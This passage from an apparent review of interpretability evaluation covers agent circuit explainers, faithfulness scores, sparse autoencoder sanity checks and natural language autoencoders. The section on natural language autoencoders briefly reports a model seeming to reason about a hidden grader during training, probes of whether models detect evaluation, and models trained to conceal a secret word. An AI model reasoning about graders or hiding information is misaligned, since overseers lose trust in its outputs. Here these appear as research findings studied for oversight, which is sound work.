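| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which suggests that the measure captures something real. On four of the circuits, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74. The correlation was 0.03 on the Pythia circuit with the disputed "previous-token" head, and flaws in the published groups may partly explain that result.

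The score depends only on how the agent groups components. An agent could group all the name movers together, describe them as punctuation detectors, and lose no points. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs, but this would make it a target for optimization. They present the score as a proof of concept that does not solve every problem they found.

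### Circuits compiled from known programs

Testing explanations on a purpose-built circuit avoids both doubtful labels and the risk that a model has already read the answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, published in June. They started with 84 small programs that a compiler called Tracr had turned into transformers. Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, so the makers of an earlier benchmark had retrained each transformer to have more natural weights while keeping every step of the program in its assigned part. These transformers resemble the graph networks with hand-set weights, except that their final weights come from training.

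Khan and colleagues traced all 163 parts of the 84 circuits back to the programs. They gave each part one of five role labels and wrote a short description of what it does. For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP in the first layer, labeled "indicator", marks every x, and an attention head in the second layer, labeled "aggregator", averages the marks.

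Their agent observes a part, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it. Two language models graded its descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Two people who graded a sample mostly agreed with these grades. The table shows the results, on scales from 0 to 1, for four models running the agent.

| Model | Role label | Description of part | Description of task | Code that ran without error |
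|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The agents look better when graded on role labels than on descriptions. Qwen chose the right label two thirds of the time, but its descriptions scored 0.25. Of the 163 parts, 72 have the label "mapper", so a program that always answered "mapper" would score 0.44. The task descriptions need a baseline too, because the agent sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs and might infer the task from those alone. Comparing the agent with a model that saw only the examples would show how much the agent gained from looking inside the circuit.

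The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or ran out of attempts before confirming a hypothesis. A score based on agreement with published descriptions would not have shown at which step they failed.

Most of these circuits are tiny, with an average of two parts, so Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. The reference answer for this circuit is again a published analysis, so the same concern about memory applies.

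### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Before anyone can explain a circuit, someone has to find it. Programs that search for circuits choose among candidates with a score also called faithfulness. An evaluator keeps the circuit's connections, replaces the signals on all the others and compares the output with that of the intact model. The replacements can be activations from another text, average activations or zeros. If $p_M$ gives the intact model's probabilities for a text $x$ and $p_S$ the circuit's, the score is

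$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first, so a higher $F$ means a closer match. This is a perturbation test on internal signals, and it has the same weakness as tests on inputs, because the remaining parts now receive signals they would not normally get.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. The circuits came from four search methods, applied to four tasks with published circuits. ACDC removes connections that turn out not to matter, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. They called one circuit worse if its top answer matched the intact model's less often on new texts. For one task, completing a range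 of years, they counted valid completions instead. Then they checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score. The loss is the gap between the two circuits' results on new texts, in percentage points, averaged over the pairs in which the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score.

| Search method | Worse circuit preferred, signals from other texts | Average loss | Worse circuit preferred, zeros | Average loss |
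|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The losses are small when the replacement signals come from other texts, which is the standard choice. The researchers tested each circuit on 100 texts with three sets of replacement signals, so one percentage point is roughly 3 answers in 300. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, and some of the reversals may be due to chance. The losses are harder to dismiss when zeros replace the signals. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidates by swapping parts of a published circuit for other parts of the model. With zeros, the worse candidate scored higher in 53.4% of pairs on the year task, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points.

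"Worse" also has a narrow meaning in these comparisons. Geng and colleagues count only the top answer, whereas $F$ compares all the probabilities, and they acknowledge that the two measures may rank circuits differently. They also replace the excluded signals with signals from other texts when measuring the answers, so their standard has some of the distortion they criticise. Known circuits mostly score well on this standard. The reference circuits for ten small constructed models matched the full model on at least 97% of answers, and the published IOI circuit matched on 99%. But a published circuit for completing software documentation matched on only 34%.

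To test whether the replaced signals caused the wrong rankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which the score had ranked the worse circuit above the better one on two separate sets of texts. They restored some of the intact model's signals and scored both circuits again. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result supports their explanation less strongly if the same restorations would often reverse a correct ranking too.

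### Splitting activations into features

Heads and MLPs are not always the most useful units, because one part can take part in many unrelated computations. A popular hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has numbers in an activation, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$, with strengths $z_j$ that are mostly zero. A common version minimises

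$$\Big\|x-\sum_j z_j d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features at once. An encoder computes the strengths, so it determines when each feature is active, and a decoder holds the directions. The formula does not require the features to make sense to people or to be the ones the network uses.

Researchers often grade the features with an automated interpretability score. One language model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description, such as "expressions about future deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's recorded activity, which is correct by definition. It does not measure whether the feature plays any part in the network's computations.

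### Random networks with readable features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test from work on heatmaps to this score. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of these models with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random models scored nearly as well as those from the trained ones.

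The score did fall close to chance when the team also gave trained models fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that a word was never represented by the same numbers twice. In most of the random networks, by contrast, a given word always enters as the same numbers, so its activations can still be recognisable several layers later, and a feature that is active on one word is very easy to describe.

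Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and the results support this explanation. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The features therefore differed in a way that the usual score did not show.

Earlier, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found that the gap was larger in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks. They suggest that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the little that a random network does, much as Yona and Greenfeld argued about heatmaps of random networks.

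### Nearly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values. Another fixes the encoder at random values, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. A milder "soft-frozen" baseline lets each decoder direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table shows their main comparison on activations from real language models.

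| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether changing some features makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French.

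The baselines are less random than they sound. The soft-frozen version, which gives the closest matches in reconstruction, interpretability and editing, still leaves its directions a lot of freedom. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with some perpendicular direction, which is far more than two random directions in a large space usually share. The encoder is also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. When the team fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. With fully fixed directions or a fixed encoder, the autoencoders reconstructed only about 0.6 of the variation.

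The concept test is the most worrying because, in one setting, fully fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features are much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder all reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per activation, recovered 43%. In an easier version with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether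 or not it recovers the true directions. The researchers call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Auditing the benchmark

Researchers compare new autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard collection of such tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked six of its scores in three ways. He repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores while autoencoders trained, and compared three of the scores with the ground truth on artificial data. Two of the other three need a real language model or real text, so they cannot be checked on artificial data.

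Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both did badly. SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. The evaluator switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In TPP, the evaluator switches off the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether other classes can still be recognised. When the evaluator switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained. This fall alone is not conclusive evidence against the scores, because longer training improves reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that better reconstruction need not mean better features.

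The artificial data provide stronger evidence. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions, yet it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders at the usual setting of ten features. Across the trained autoencoders, the rank correlation between SCR and recovery of the true directions was 0.65 at ten features and −0.64 at 500. For TPP, the correlation at ten features was about zero.

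The best score was a version of the concept test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but it did not distinguish well between variants of the same design. When four variants were each trained from three random starting points, several of the scores ranked a different variant first for each starting point, so the winner of a single comparison would have depended mostly on luck.

The automated interpretability score was fairly repeatable. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. If this holds for Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, their gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is real, and the score does detect the loss from nearly random directions but registers it as small.

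### Do readable features give better control?

Some people want features so that they can "steer" a model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, for example to make it write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model graded the steered texts on whether they contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

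The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a random pair steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active features, and it disappeared among those with several hundred.

Wang and colleagues then chose features for steering by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the steering scores, from 0.133 to 0.328 on one model. The correlation between interpretability and the improvement was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero, and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering features. The result does not quite support this conclusion, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering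 score after selection. If interpretable autoencoders start with slightly higher steering scores and all autoencoders gain about equally, the interpretable ones will still score slightly higher after selection.

The two scores also serve different purposes. A feature can be a clear sign that a text mentions cake without being a good way to make the model write about cake. An evaluator who wants to steer the model should test steering directly, while someone who wants to understand the model needs evidence that it uses the feature in normal operation, which neither score provides.

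### Describing activations in English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the list of features with ordinary language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. A shortened second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of $h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small.

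Developers already use the method in safety checks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports cases, found with this method, in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed during training to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. It therefore matters whether a description that passes the reconstruction test is true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test cannot establish this. They imagine a description whose first half says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second half says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, in which case deleting the second half would not affect the reconstruction. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model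 is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the estimate $\hat h$. A description can therefore score well by leading the reconstructor to the right activation, even if what it says about the activation's purpose is false.

By contrast, researchers tested the role of a feature in another Claude model by intervening on it. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the feature's role would probably have failed this test.

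The original team's measurements partly support the argument. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that reconstruction rewards closeness, and that true claims help because they tend to be closest. The team did not test claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a less technical account, reports that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves, but the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

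Steering experiments can support some descriptions. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's output described a plan to end on "rabbit". The team changed the word to "mouse", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. So words about a plan can affect the reconstruction, and they can be correct. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from steering Claude rather than from the reconstruction score.

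Some of the disagreement depends on what a description should be faithful to. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) asks only whether each claim is true of the activation, not what the model then does with it. Reconstruction is more relevant to that narrower question, though the paper repeats the original team's warning that nothing in the training objective forces descriptions to be faithful. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* is even more cautious. It calls a description that says a recipe is about dogs "implausible" rather than "false", because nobody can rule out that the description reflects the underlying computation.

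Planted answers help here as well. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. Verbalising the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's revealed the word for most of the altered models. This is strong evidence that the descriptions carry real information, but only about what an activation contains, which Šekrst and Geld do not dispute.

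The original team treats descriptions as hypotheses and checked its case-study findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where people most want the tool. To test whether a model suspects it is being evaluated, the team varied how realistic the prompts were, and the descriptions changed as expected. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and normal use, but the result would be the same whether that state is a belief about being tested or just a response to artificial-looking prompts. Šekrst and Geld propose printing claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking claims about what it does as unverified until someone has changed the state and observed the model.

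### Wrong answers and other routes to a high score

The disputed labels for attention heads are the only clear cases where the reference answer is doubtful. Haklay and colleagues discovered the problem by re-examining the network, and an evaluator can do the same whenever an agent's experiments contradict a published label. Compiled circuits mostly avoid this problem, as long as the same component still carries out each step of the program after retraining.

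In the other failures, something can score well without having the property people want, and a better reference answer would not have prevented this. The published analysis of the IOI circuit may be entirely correct, but a model can still recite it. The recorded activity of a feature is exact, but a random network also has features that are easy to predict. A natural language autoencoder can be checked against the true activation, but a description can recover that activation while misstating its purpose. Circuit faithfulness uses the intact model's real output, which a circuit can match partly because it happens to work well with the replaced signals. On SCR, 11 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one, so SCR must reward something other than recovering true features.

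To detect these failures, evaluators need to score something that ought to fail, such as an agent that cannot run experiments, an autoencoder trained on a random network, or a description with a false claim about purpose. If it scores nearly as well as the real explanation, the score does not measure what the evaluators intended.
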